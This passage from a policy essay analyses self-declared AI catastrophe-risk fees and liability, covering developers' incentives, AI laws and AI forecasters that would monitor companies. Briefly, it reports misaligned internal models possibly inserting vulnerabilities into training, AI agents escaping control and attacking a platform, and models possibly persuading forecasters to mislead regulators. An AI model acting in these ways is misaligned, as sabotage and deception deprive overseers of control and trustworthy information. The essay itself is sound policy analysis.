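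Payment in lottery chances would work badly for AI catastrophe risk. Suppose the developer put up $40 billion, and a draw at the end of the year decided whether it lost the money. If it had declared a 1% risk, it would have a 98% chance of losing the money after a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance if there had been none. A court would occasionally have to take $40 billion from a company that had harmed nobody. The incentive to declare the true risk would also be weak, because declaring 0.1% instead of a true 1% would cost the developer only about $3 million on average.

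Even then the lottery would not remove the bias. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their method fails when the person has a private stake in the event. They cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule works in that case unless its designer fully knows the person's attitude to risk. A developer always has such a stake. Suppose the developer with $100 billion believes the risk is 1%, and a catastrophe would also destroy $40 billion of its business. It would still declare about 2.1% under this lottery.

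The lottery could work better in Trout's proposed survey of independent experts, whose rewards would be modest and would not depend on a disaster. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to the Bayesian Truth Serum, the method Trout would use to reward the experts.

Correcting each developer's figure as Offerman and colleagues did would require test questions with billions of dollars at stake, since people may be cautious about large sums and relaxed about small ones. Developers would also have a reason to cheat by pretending to be cautious in the test if the regulator revised cautious developers' declarations downwards.

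The regulator could instead use the developer's accounts to infer the true probability from the declaration. If the developer with $100 billion declares 1.7%, the formula gives a true probability of 1% for an owner with logarithmic utility and 1.7% for one that cares only about its average bill. The regulator would not know which figure was right, but could treat the declaration as a range from 1% to 1.7%. This would cost the regulator little, because it would need the accounts anyway to check that the developer could pay.

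A smaller liability would also reduce the distortion. Cutting the fee scale from $10 billion to $1 billion, with no added constant, would lower the declaration from 1.7% to 1.05%, but it would make the incentive to be honest ten times weaker. The quadratic pair is a compromise, under which the developer would declare about 1.4% with liability capped at $40 billion and a fee scale of $1 trillion.

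### What over-declaration costs

The extra $16 million that the developer with $100 billion pays on average goes to the government, which can bear the larger loss after a catastrophe more easily than the developer can. This resembles ordinary insurance, and both sides may be better off.

Over-declaration doesn't necessarily make the developer less careful either. The higher declaration reduces its liability from $46.1 billion to $40.9 billion, but its fear of the remaining loss more than offsets this. Reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $5.2 million to this developer, compared with $4.6 million to one that cares only about its average bill. The same reduction is worth $6 million to society when a catastrophe costs $60 billion, so in this example risk aversion brings the developer's incentive closer to society's.

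Differences in risk aversion can make a safer company pay a higher fee than a more dangerous one. A company with $1 trillion and a true risk of 1.5% would declare about 1.56%, less than the 1.7% declared by the company with $100 billion and a true risk of 1%. The safer company would pay $168 million and the more dangerous one $156 million. Across an industry, such differences would favour large companies and those with diversified shareholders, and could drive out smaller rivals that were safer.

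Under-declaration by companies that can't pay is a more serious error than exaggeration by companies that can. The exaggeration in these examples is never more than about fourfold, and a company that fears a catastrophe still has reason to prevent one. A company with little to lose may declare almost no risk, however high it believes the risk to be, so a regulator that ranked developers by their declarations could rank some of the most dangerous among the safest.

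## How do short horizons change what is declared?

The delay between the fee and any liability leads a developer to declare too little risk, which is the opposite of the effect of risk aversion. The developer pays the fee up front, but it may not pay the liability until years later, after investigations and appeals. By then, the executive who chose the figure may work somewhere else. A lower declaration reduces the fee now and increases the liability later, so anyone who gives less weight to later payments has a reason to declare less.

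### The horizon weight

The horizon weight, d, is the share of a future liability that counts in today's decision. It is 1 for an owner who doesn't discount the future and expects to pay in full. A developer with a lower d chooses the declaration that minimises F(q) + dpL(q) instead of F(q) + pL(q). A developer with a d of 1 would minimise the same sum if its true probability were dp, and under a truthful schedule it would then declare dp. The developer with the lower d therefore also declares dp, even though its true probability is p. This holds for every truthful schedule, so a regulator can't prevent the under-declaration by switching from the logarithmic price list to the quadratic pair.

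Suppose six years pass between the declaration and the judgment, and the developer discounts future payments at 15% a year. A dollar owed in six years then counts as 1 ÷ 1.15⁶, or 43 cents, so a developer that believes its risk is 1% declares 0.43%. If the executive who decides also has a 50% chance of leaving before the judgment, and would bear none of the cost after leaving, the dollar counts as about 22 cents and the declaration falls to about 0.22%.

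On the original price list, declaring 0.22% instead of 1% cuts the fee from $100 million to $22 million and raises the liability from $46.1 billion to $61.4 billion. The lower declaration adds $75 million to the company's average bill, but by the executive's calculation it saves $45 million.

Short horizons also reduce the declared maximum loss. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose honest declaration was $3.2 billion, would declare about $1.5 billion if d were 0.22.

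Short horizons also weaken the incentive to reduce risk. To this executive, removing a hundredth of a percentage point of risk is worth dL(dp) times the reduction, or about $1.3 million. The same reduction is worth $4.6 million to a patient owner and $6 million to society if a catastrophe costs $60 billion.

| What the decision-maker assumes | Horizon weight | Declaration if the true probability is 1% | Fee |
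|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, discounted at 4% | 0.79 | 0.79% | $79 million |
| Six years at 9.5% | 0.58 | 0.58% | $58 million |
| Six years at 15% | 0.43 | 0.43% | $43 million |
| Six years at 15%, with an even chance of leaving first | 0.22 | 0.22% | $22 million |
| Nineteen years at 15% | 0.07 | 0.07% | $7 million |

### Corporate discount rates

Some discounting is reasonable. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, 79 cents invested today will cover a dollar owed in six years, so even a very patient owner would declare 0.79%.

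Companies often use much higher discount rates. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) compares the discount rates companies reported to investors, which are the minimum returns they required on new projects, with the companies' own estimates of their cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders expect. When the cost of capital changes by one percentage point, companies adjust their discount rates by only 0.25 points and take many years to catch up, according to NBER's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*. In standard theory, the two move together.

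The slides *Sticky Discount Rates* cite Intuit, a software company whose managers reported in 2014 that they required a 15% return, although their capital cost about 9% or 9.5%. That gap alone would lower the horizon weight over six years from about 0.58 to 0.43. Lower interest rates would not quickly close the gap. If Intuit's cost of capital had fallen by two points and its required return by only half a point, the weight would have risen from 0.43 to 0.44.

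Gormsen and Huber note that most firms use just one discount rate to value future cash flows. A developer that requires a 15% return on data centres might well discount a future court award against it at 15% too. That rate is a target for investments, and under textbook finance it would not necessarily apply to a debt that comes due in a disaster.

### Executives who can sell or leave

The assumed 50% chance of leaving within six years may be too high for a company controlled by its founders. Pay can shorten an executive's horizon even if they stay. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay came as stock and options. The board also promised stock to him and to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Some of that stock depended on their staying at the company, and some on its stock market listing.

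Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Employees, former employees and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The remaining locked shares become available for sale on a schedule lasting about a year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Someone who sold everything at the end of that year would have held no shares for five years by the time of the judgment in the example.

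Selling shares early can make executives short-sighted when investors know much less about the probability of a catastrophe than the people running the company. An executive who declares 0.22% instead of 1% raises this year's profit by $78 million, while the larger expected liability stays mostly hidden from investors. If investors knew the true probability, they would pay less for the shares today, and the seller would bear the cost of the later liability.

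Anthropic also has unusual protections against short-term pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, so outside investors can't easily force them to chase quarterly profits. These arrangements might well make the founders more patient, but they can't make up for a missing financial incentive. Neither a lower fee nor a larger liability would affect the trustees financially.

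The founders have also promised to give 80% of their shares to charity. That promise reduces what they would personally gain from a low fee and lose from a large liability by the same proportion, so it does not change their horizon weight.

### Slow courts and hidden harms

Six years may be optimistic. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The US Supreme Court settled the amount only in 2008, when it cut the award to about $500 million. Exxon had paid for the clean-up much sooner, but at a 15% discount rate, a debt due after nineteen years has a weight of just 0.07. A self-declared risk scheme would save some time by fixing the sum in advance. But while the cause of the Exxon spill was obvious, lawyers might still argue for years after an AI catastrophe about whose model was involved.

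Some harms also take years to appear, such as those from asbestos. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies hazards of this kind. A company facing large damages has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the long delay gives it many ways to do so, such as handing the dangerous work to a separate company.

AI could produce hidden harms of this kind. Anthropic warned in its listing prospectus that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A flaw that entered a model this year might cause a disaster three years later.

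The regulator would then have to decide which declaration applied. If it used the one in force when the disaster happened, a developer could create a hidden danger under a low declaration and raise the figure after discovering the danger. If it used the one in force when the developer trained the flawed model, the original figure would still apply, but three more years of discounting at 15% would lower d from 0.43 to 0.28.

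### Moving the hazard to a small company

Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb similarly found that when companies risked lawsuits over workers' exposure to hazardous materials, they became less likely to keep every stage of production in-house, and small firms produced more of the industry's output.

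These studies show that industry structure changed when liability grew, but they don't prove that every new small firm existed to escape it. Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2018) provides more direct evidence by comparing companies before and after a Supreme Court ruling that gave parent corporations stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 10%. Shares in the parents most exposed to the change earned abnormal returns of over 1%, which suggests that investors valued the protection.

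*Liability and organizational choice* shows that contracting out can leave the parent worse off, because a nearly insolvent contractor has little reason to be careful and its accidents may create more liability than the parent avoids by hiring it. But contracting out becomes more attractive to an AI developer if the harm takes long enough to appear. If the parent expects a one in three chance of having shed the liability before judgment, a horizon weight of 0.43 falls to 0.29.

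### Racing and the value of future money

A developer in a race may want money now far more than its ordinary discount rate suggests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an existential race for market share that leads AI companies to invest too little in safety research relative to other work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down alone. A company that believed it could earn 40% a year by buying more chips would have a six-year horizon weight of 0.13.

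For now, however, the fee in the example is too small to matter much in such a race. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so saving $78 million on the fee would hardly help it win. A month's delay for safety testing could cost far more. Racing therefore probably affects how much risk a company takes more than what it declares. The same accounts also list roughly $800 billion in commitments to computing power, so the cash Anthropic has today may not be there after a judgment.

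Some people in the industry may also doubt that money will matter much after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They might expect machines to make everyone rich or kill them. An executive who thought there was an even chance that a debt would be meaningless by the time it came due would cut d from 0.43 to 0.22, the same reduction as for an even chance of leaving.

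We have no good measure of how common this belief is among the people who would choose a declaration. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Someone who expected a 25% chance of that within six years would have a d of about 0.32, before counting any chance of great abundance. Six years is also a long time to people who expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement perhaps less than a year away.

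Expecting transformative AI doesn't always lower d. Someone who thinks today's wealth will decide who has power afterwards may fear a large future debt more than a fee today.

### Changing the slope or the date of the fee

If the regulator knew d, it could correct the declaration by making the liability fall 1/d times as steeply. At a d of 0.22, liabilities on the logarithmic list would have to be about 4.6 times as large, or $213 billion at a declared 1%, which few developers could pay.

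The regulator could instead keep the original liabilities and cut the fee to 22% of its former level. The impatient developer would again declare 1%, but a mistaken declaration of 0.1% would cost it only $30 million by its own estimate. Under either schedule, a patient developer would declare 4.6% when its true probability was 1%.

The regulator would have difficulty finding out each developer's d. It could offer a choice between paying $1 million now and $2 million in six years, since a developer with a d below 0.5 would prefer to wait. But if a developer knew that choosing to wait would lead to steeper liabilities, it would pay the $1 million to appear patient.

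Collecting the fee in arrears would make the honest declaration the cheapest again, without anyone needing to know d. If the fee came due six years after the declaration, at the same time as the judgment, an executive would discount both payments equally and be equally likely to have left before either.

But the government would have to wait six years for its money, and some developers might fail first. It could ask for a deposit now, but that is also an early payment. If the deposit grew to the full fee at 4% interest and the developer discounted the liability at 15%, the developer would declare 0.55%, even with no chance of leaving. The fee and the judgment might also come due on different dates. If the fee came due after six years and the judgment after nine, the same developer would declare 0.66%.

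Charging fees in arrears also does not improve safety. The executive with a d of 0.22 would value removing a hundredth of a percentage point of risk at $1.0 million, down from $1.3 million, because an honest declaration carries a smaller liability and the executive still discounts that liability heavily.

### Interest on damages and deferred pay

If interest ran from the date of declaration, the liability would grow while the developer waited. At 15% a year, a $46.1 billion liability would reach $106.5 billion after six years. That interest would exactly offset a 15% discount rate however long the case took, so the developer would no longer gain by delaying it. Interest at 4% would offset only part of the discount, and a developer with no chance of escaping liability would declare a risk of 0.55%. A high rate would also make long-delayed debts too large for anyone to collect. After nineteen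 years at 15%, the same liability would be about $655 billion.

Interest does not influence an executive who expects to leave before it is paid. Deferred pay can help, provided the amount the executive could lose depends on the declaration.

A company could charge the executive one ten-thousandth of the fee and hold back enough pay, even after they left, to cover the same share of the liability. Declaring 1% would cost the executive $10,000 now and put $4.6 million at risk. Someone paid $18 million a year could cover that, but falsely declaring 0.1% would raise their expected cost by only about $14,000, which a founder who had just sold $280 million of stock would barely notice. If the share were one two-hundredth, the founder would have $230 million at risk, and the same false declaration would raise their expected cost by about $700,000.

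The table applies these remedies to the executive with a true probability of 1%, a 15% discount rate and an even chance of leaving within six years. It assumes that everyone can pay.

| Remedy | Declared probability | Value to the executive of removing 0.01 percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22% | $1.3 million |
| Deferred pay that fully offsets the chance of leaving | 0.43% | $2.4 million |
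| Damages that grow at 15% a year | 0.5% | $2.6 million |
| Fee due on the same date as the judgment | 1% | $1.0 million |
| Liability slope 4.6 times as steep | 1% | $4.6 million |
| Deferred pay and 15% interest together | 1% | $4.6 million |

Combining interest with deferred pay is probably the best practical choice. Each removes one known cause of the delay problem, and the regulator does not have to guess a single number to account for everything an executive is weighing. Neither would help with someone who thought money would soon be worthless.

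Insurance would also help, because it would turn the distant liability into a premium due now. But Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Declaring more than once a year

A yearly declaration can go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that AI "time horizons" on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It is unrelated to the horizon weight.

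Catastrophic risk need not grow at the same rate, since safeguards may improve too. But suppose it did, and the risk from a developer's models rose from an annual rate of 0.3% in January to 3% by the end of December. The honest declaration for the whole year would be about 1.2%. A developer that considered only its January models would declare 0.3%. With quarterly declarations, the honest figure would rise from about 0.1% for the first quarter to nearly 0.6% for the last, and the regulator would see the increase as it happened.

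The regulator would have to adjust the price list for quarterly declarations. Four quarterly declarations of 0.25% cost the same in fees as one annual declaration of 1%, but each carries $13.9 billion more liability than the annual one. Subtracting that amount from each quarterly liability would restore the original terms without changing the incentive to declare honestly.

More frequent declarations would do little to correct short horizons, though, because most of the delay comes after the catastrophe. Moving from yearly to quarterly declarations would shorten the average wait by only about four and a half months, which would raise the six-year weight from 0.43 to 0.46.

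### Cautious and impatient at the same time

Risk aversion raises declarations and impatience lowers them, but the two errors cancel only by luck. The developer with $100 billion and logarithmic utility declared 1.7% when it believed the risk was 1%. If it also gives the liability a horizon weight of 0.22, it acts as if the probability were 0.22% and declares about 0.47%.

With a horizon weight of 0.54, the two errors would cancel exactly for this developer at a true probability of 1%. But it would declare 0.15% when the true probability was 0.1%, and 4% when it was 5%. So even a developer whose caution and patience never changed would declare the true probability at only one level of risk.

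The four developers in the next table would all declare 0.47% and pay a $47 million fee. The cautious ones have $100 billion and logarithmic utility, while the others care only about their average bill.

| Developer | Horizon weight | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and patient | 1 | 0.22% |
| Indifferent to risk and patient | 1 | 0.47% |
| Cautious and impatient | 0.22 | 1% |
| Indifferent to risk and impatient | 0.22 | 2.2% |

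The last developer is ten times as dangerous as the first, and the regulator can't tell this from their declarations. It could narrow the range by looking at their accounts, published discount rates and share-sale schedules, but none of these show how much the developers think money will be worth after transformative AI.

Comparing one developer's declarations over time is somewhat more reliable. If a developer cares only about its average bill and its horizon weight stays the same, whatever that weight is, then raising its declaration from 0.2% to 0.4% means its true probability has doubled. But a stock market listing, a new chief executive or a sudden fear of losing the race could change the weight between declarations.

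## What happens when the declared figure is used for other purposes?

A truthful schedule makes honesty the cheapest choice only if the declaration affects nothing except the fee and the liability. That would be hard to guarantee, because governments, investors and victims' lawyers would all want to act on a developer's own estimate of its catastrophic risk. Most of what they might do would punish high declarations, which would give developers another reason to declare low.

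Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below use the logarithmic price list with a fee scale of $10 billion. In them, the developer cares only about its expected cost, doesn't discount the future and can pay what it owes.

### A licence refused above 1%

Suppose the government refuses to license a new model if its developer declares a risk above 1%. A developer with a true probability of 2% expects to pay $982 million if it declares 2% and $1,021 million if it declares 1%. The false declaration costs it only about $39 million, so it will declare 1% whenever release is worth more than that. (If a refusal would also spare the developer some of its fee and liability, what matters is the value of release after subtracting those savings.)

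| True probability | Extra expected cost of declaring 1% |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | $0.5 million |
| 1.5% | $11 million |
| 2% | $39 million |
| 5% | $405 million |
| 10% | $1.4 billion |

If release were worth $5.6 billion, about a month of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, every developer with a true probability between 1% and roughly 25% would declare exactly 1%. The government would license them all and be unable to tell them apart. Only declarations below 1% would still be honest.

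A larger fee scale would not solve this. The scale would have to be about $259 billion to stop the developer at 2% from lying to get a release worth $1 billion, and the liability for declaring 1% would then be about $1.2 trillion. For a developer at 1.1%, it would have to be about $21 trillion. The scale has to grow this much because small lies cost very little under any smooth truthful schedule, while the licence is worth as much to a developer at 1.1% as to one at 0.9%.

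The government could instead charge for the licence. If release were worth $1 billion to every developer, an extra $1 billion charge on declarations of 1% or less would remove the reason to lie. But the value of release varies between developers, and the government doesn't know it. Risky developers that valued release at more than the charge would still declare 1%, while some safe developers that valued it at less would declare just over 1% to avoid paying.

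The government could also drop the cut-off and rely on the fees and liability. A developer that honestly declares 5% expects to pay about $2 billion, so it would go ahead only if it expected to earn more than that. A government that wanted a firm limit on risk would have to base the licence on an estimate from someone other than the developer.

### Investors and customers

Bad publicity works like a second fee. If each percentage point a developer declares costs it $100 million in lost sales on top of the $100 million fee, it does best by declaring half its true probability. In general, if its true probability is p and publicity costs it c dollars for every dollar of fee, it does best by declaring p ÷ (1 + c).

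Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. For a company of that value, a 0.01% fall in share price is a loss of $175 million. If each percentage point declared lowered the share price by that much, a developer that cared about its share price as much as its bill would declare 0.36% when its true probability was 1%. If each point lowered the price by 1%, the developer would declare less than 0.006%.

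If investors corrected for this by multiplying every declaration by 2.75, a developer that honestly declared 1% would appear to have a 2.75% risk, so it would still have to understate its risk.

Keeping the declared figure secret would help only if the fee were secret too, because anyone who saw a $100 million fee in a company's accounts could work out that the company had declared 1%. The regulator could also reduce the fee to allow for the harm from publicity, but that harm would differ between developers and change with the news.

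### The figure in court

After a catastrophe, a court might order a developer to pay more if it had declared a high risk, on the grounds that it knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Under the price list, each doubling of the declared probability removes about $6.9 billion of liability. If each doubling also added $3.5 billion to the court's award, the developer would declare half its true probability. If it added $6.9 billion, the two effects would cancel, and the developer would declare the lowest figure allowed.

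Lawyers already use AI companies' statements about risk against them. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that the company's assurances about its safeguards misled the public. A declared probability could hurt a developer in both ways, because a high figure would suggest that the developer knew of the danger and a low figure would suggest that it hid the danger.

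A statute could prevent this by barring the declaration as evidence in other lawsuits. Victims would then lose evidence that could help them if they had to prove that the developer was careless. That loss would matter much less under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault.

### What the law attaches to developers' statements

No American frontier AI law requires developers to declare a probability of catastrophe and pay according to it, but several attach consequences to what developers say about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that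 large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and send the state an assessment of their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

That prohibition is fairly weak. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers exempted reasonable, good-faith statements by developers and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, declaring 0.1% instead of 1% saves $90 million in fees on the price list. A comment on the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggests that the prohibition may also encourage silence, because a company that says nothing about catastrophic risk can't say anything false. If declarations were compulsory, the company would have to state at least one number.

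To turn SB 53 into a self-declared risk scheme, California would have to require developers to declare a probability for a fixed period, charge a fee on it and create the tied liability. It would also have to define the declared event as an incident, such as one that kills more than 50 people, because the chance of a "foreseeable and material risk" makes little sense and a developer could argue after a disaster that it had not been foreseeable. The 50-person threshold is also low for this price list. An incident that seriously injured 51 people would cost a developer that had declared 1% an extra $46.1 billion, or about $920 million with a fee scale of $200 million.

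According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the core of California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks and publish a safety framework. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional. The New York and Illinois laws would need the same additions as SB 53, though Illinois would have an evaluator who could examine the evidence behind a declaration.

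The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is the bill with the most useful provisions. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as California's. It would require developers to publish their assessment results with each new model and prohibit them from knowingly making inaccurate statements in those reports, though it too excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so at the maximum rate, a developer that saved $90 million by lying would lose those savings in about three months. But the government would first have to prove that the developer did not believe its own figure.

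The bill would also require large developers to register every year and pay a fee, which would only cover the cost of running the register. Congress could add a declared probability of catastrophe to the registration form and base the fee on it, but it would still have to create the liability tied to that declaration.

It would be harder to separate the declaration from the bill's other powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A high declaration would be an obvious reason to consider suspension, so developers would face something like the licence refused above 1%, but without knowing the limit. Congress could bar the Secretary from seeing declarations, but that would be hard to defend afterwards if a company had declared a 20% risk and the official with the power to stop it had not been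 allowed to know.

If the bill passed, it would probably prevent a state from adding its own scheme, because it bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risk or what their tests found. It would leave general liability law in place.

Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government might also gain the power to block releases, with a role for federal courts. The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,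 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

A declaration would fit badly with both a duty of care and a blocking power. Under a duty of care, a declared risk of 5% would help show that a developer knew its precautions were inadequate. Under a blocking power, it would make a block more likely. The Senate would need to restrict both uses before adding a fee and liability tied to the declaration.

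The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. The bill attaches no consequences to what a developer says about its risk, so a state would have to add the declaration, the fee and a second debt that fell as the declared risk rose. Victims would not need the declaration to win compensation under strict liability, so the state could more easily keep it out of court. However, the bill also preserves negligence claims, in which lawyers would still want to know what the developer had believed.

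### Whose catastrophe was it?

One objection to any liability scheme for AI is that a disaster may involve several developers. A criminal might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the software for it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims could collect full compensation from any developer in the chain that produced the harmful model. That developer could then recover part of it from the others, in proportion to their contributions. The chain would include a company that built a model and one that retrained it, but not necessarily the makers of two separate models that a criminal used together.

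Shared responsibility changes what developers declare, though not always for the worse. If a developer expects to bear half of its scheduled liability, it does best to declare half the true probability. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and two developers would share the blame equally. Each would declare 0.5%, and the two declarations would add up to the correct 1%. If each had to pay its scheduled liability in full, each would declare 1%, and a regulator that added the figures would count the catastrophe twice.

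Catastrophes that nobody can trace to a developer are a bigger problem. If a developer with a true probability of 1% expects investigators to trace only 60% of the catastrophes it causes, it declares 0.6%. Being hard to trace cuts its expected annual bill from $561 million to $367 million, a saving of $194 million. A developer could make itself harder to trace by keeping poor records of how people use its models.

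The law could respond by requiring usage records and presuming that a developer without them was responsible. That would not work for models that anyone can download and run privately. For those, the Future of Life Institute would make the original developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those involving modified versions. Investigators would still have to identify which model was involved. Singer and colleagues say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but a court deciding who owed $46 billion would need much more information than that.

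### Splitting the company

The price list alone gives a solvent developer no reason to split itself up, but the licence does. A developer with a 2% risk could divide its work between two companies with a 1% risk each, and both could honestly declare 1% and get a licence. This would raise the total expected bill by about $139 million. A false declaration would cost only $39 million, but a cautious legal department might prefer to split the company and declare honestly.

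Lawmakers have partly anticipated this in the FRONTIER Act, which combines affiliates' revenue and spending to determine whether a developer is large enough for the stricter rules. The bill's emergency orders also bind affiliates and successors. A declaration scheme could similarly require one declaration for the whole group. But Congress would need to fix the bill's definition of an affiliate, which covers only control "through an intermediary" and, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

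The Future of Life Institute's bill covers direct and indirect control, but only by companies with day-to-day authority over how a model is built, tested or released. A parent company that left those decisions to a poorly funded subsidiary might not be covered. Requiring each company to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance would be a better safeguard, because it would apply to independent contractors as well as subsidiaries.

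### Reasons not to know

Developers may also avoid studying their own risk. If the declaration sets only the fee and liability, a developer that believes its risk is 1% would pay up to about $37 million for a study that is equally likely to show 0.2% or 1.8%. If the government also refuses licences to developers that declare more than 1%, a developer that would declare the result honestly has a 50% chance of being refused after the study. When release is worth $500 million, that is an average loss of $250 million. This exceeds the $37 million benefit, so the developer is better off without the study.

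A developer willing to lie would still want the study, because knowing the truth would be worth about $24 million to it even though it would declare 1% after a bad result. But the study would then be strong evidence that the developer had lied. A strict penalty for knowingly false declarations could therefore lead a company to do less research rather than to declare honestly.

Lawsuits create the same temptation. According to the California complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that had never counted such incidents would have had no number to admit. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

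Governments can respond by making the research compulsory, as the laws on risk assessments begin to do. The FRONTIER Act's exception for honest mistakes also helps, because it protects only statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that had deliberately avoided looking for a danger might not qualify. But a company can comply with such rules by commissioning a narrow study that is unlikely to find anything. Keeping internal risk studies out of damages suits would remove more of the temptation to avoid research, but it would make it harder for victims to prove fault where they had to.

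### Who sets the schedule

The dispute in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A declaration scheme would shift much of that dispute to how high the fees should be. If developers persuaded the government to cut the fee scale from $10 billion to $1 billion, they would pay a tenth of the fee, and lying would also cost them a tenth as much.

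Everyone can see a change to a published fee schedule, whereas a regulator that decides each licence separately can do favours more quietly. But a single schedule would also give the whole industry the same thing to lobby against. The legislature could set the fees itself and let officials raise them but not lower them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar one-way rule, but it favours developers, because officials could only raise the size thresholds above which the Act's requirements apply.

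The agency that collects the money should not decide whether a catastrophe has happened, because it would gain tens of billions of dollars by finding that one had. A court could make that decision instead, but it could not determine whether the fee scale was right. The right scale depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do, how much developers could pay and how much inaccuracy in the declarations the public would accept.

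### AI forecasters with access to company records

A government that wants to restrict dangerous models could base its decisions on a separate risk estimate instead of the declared figure. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a public or independent agency run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued with its plans. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a set time.

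Abaluck would define each event as precisely as a contract on a betting market. One example is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, after OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model was necessary for it or contributed substantially to it. A self-declared risk scheme could use definitions like this, though a court would still have to decide whether the model had contributed enough.

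The accuracy of the forecasts is less certain. Abaluck found that the best AI models were about as good as the median member of the public at general forecasting questions but still worse than proven expert forecasters. The AI forecasters would have inside information that the experts lacked. Abaluck would test them first on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results. Human forecasts would supplement theirs until the AI forecasters matched the experts.

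Those tests would be a poor check on forecasts of rare disasters. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast. Forecasting 0.1% for events that have a 1% chance worsens the score by only 0.00008 on average. The gap between two of the AI models Abaluck compares is 0.015, nearly 200 times as large. A forecaster could therefore do very well on the test questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten about catastrophes, without anyone noticing.

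Companies or their models might also hide information, or the models might persuade the forecasters to mislead the regulator. Abaluck's safeguards include using forecasters from several sources and not telling companies which ones. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run without outside network access and release only probabilities and sealed explanations. Companies that wilfully hid information could face large fines, lose their permission to train models or be prosecuted, but Abaluck accepts that nobody could fully prevent models from hiding code. Abaluck doesn't specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, but says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action.

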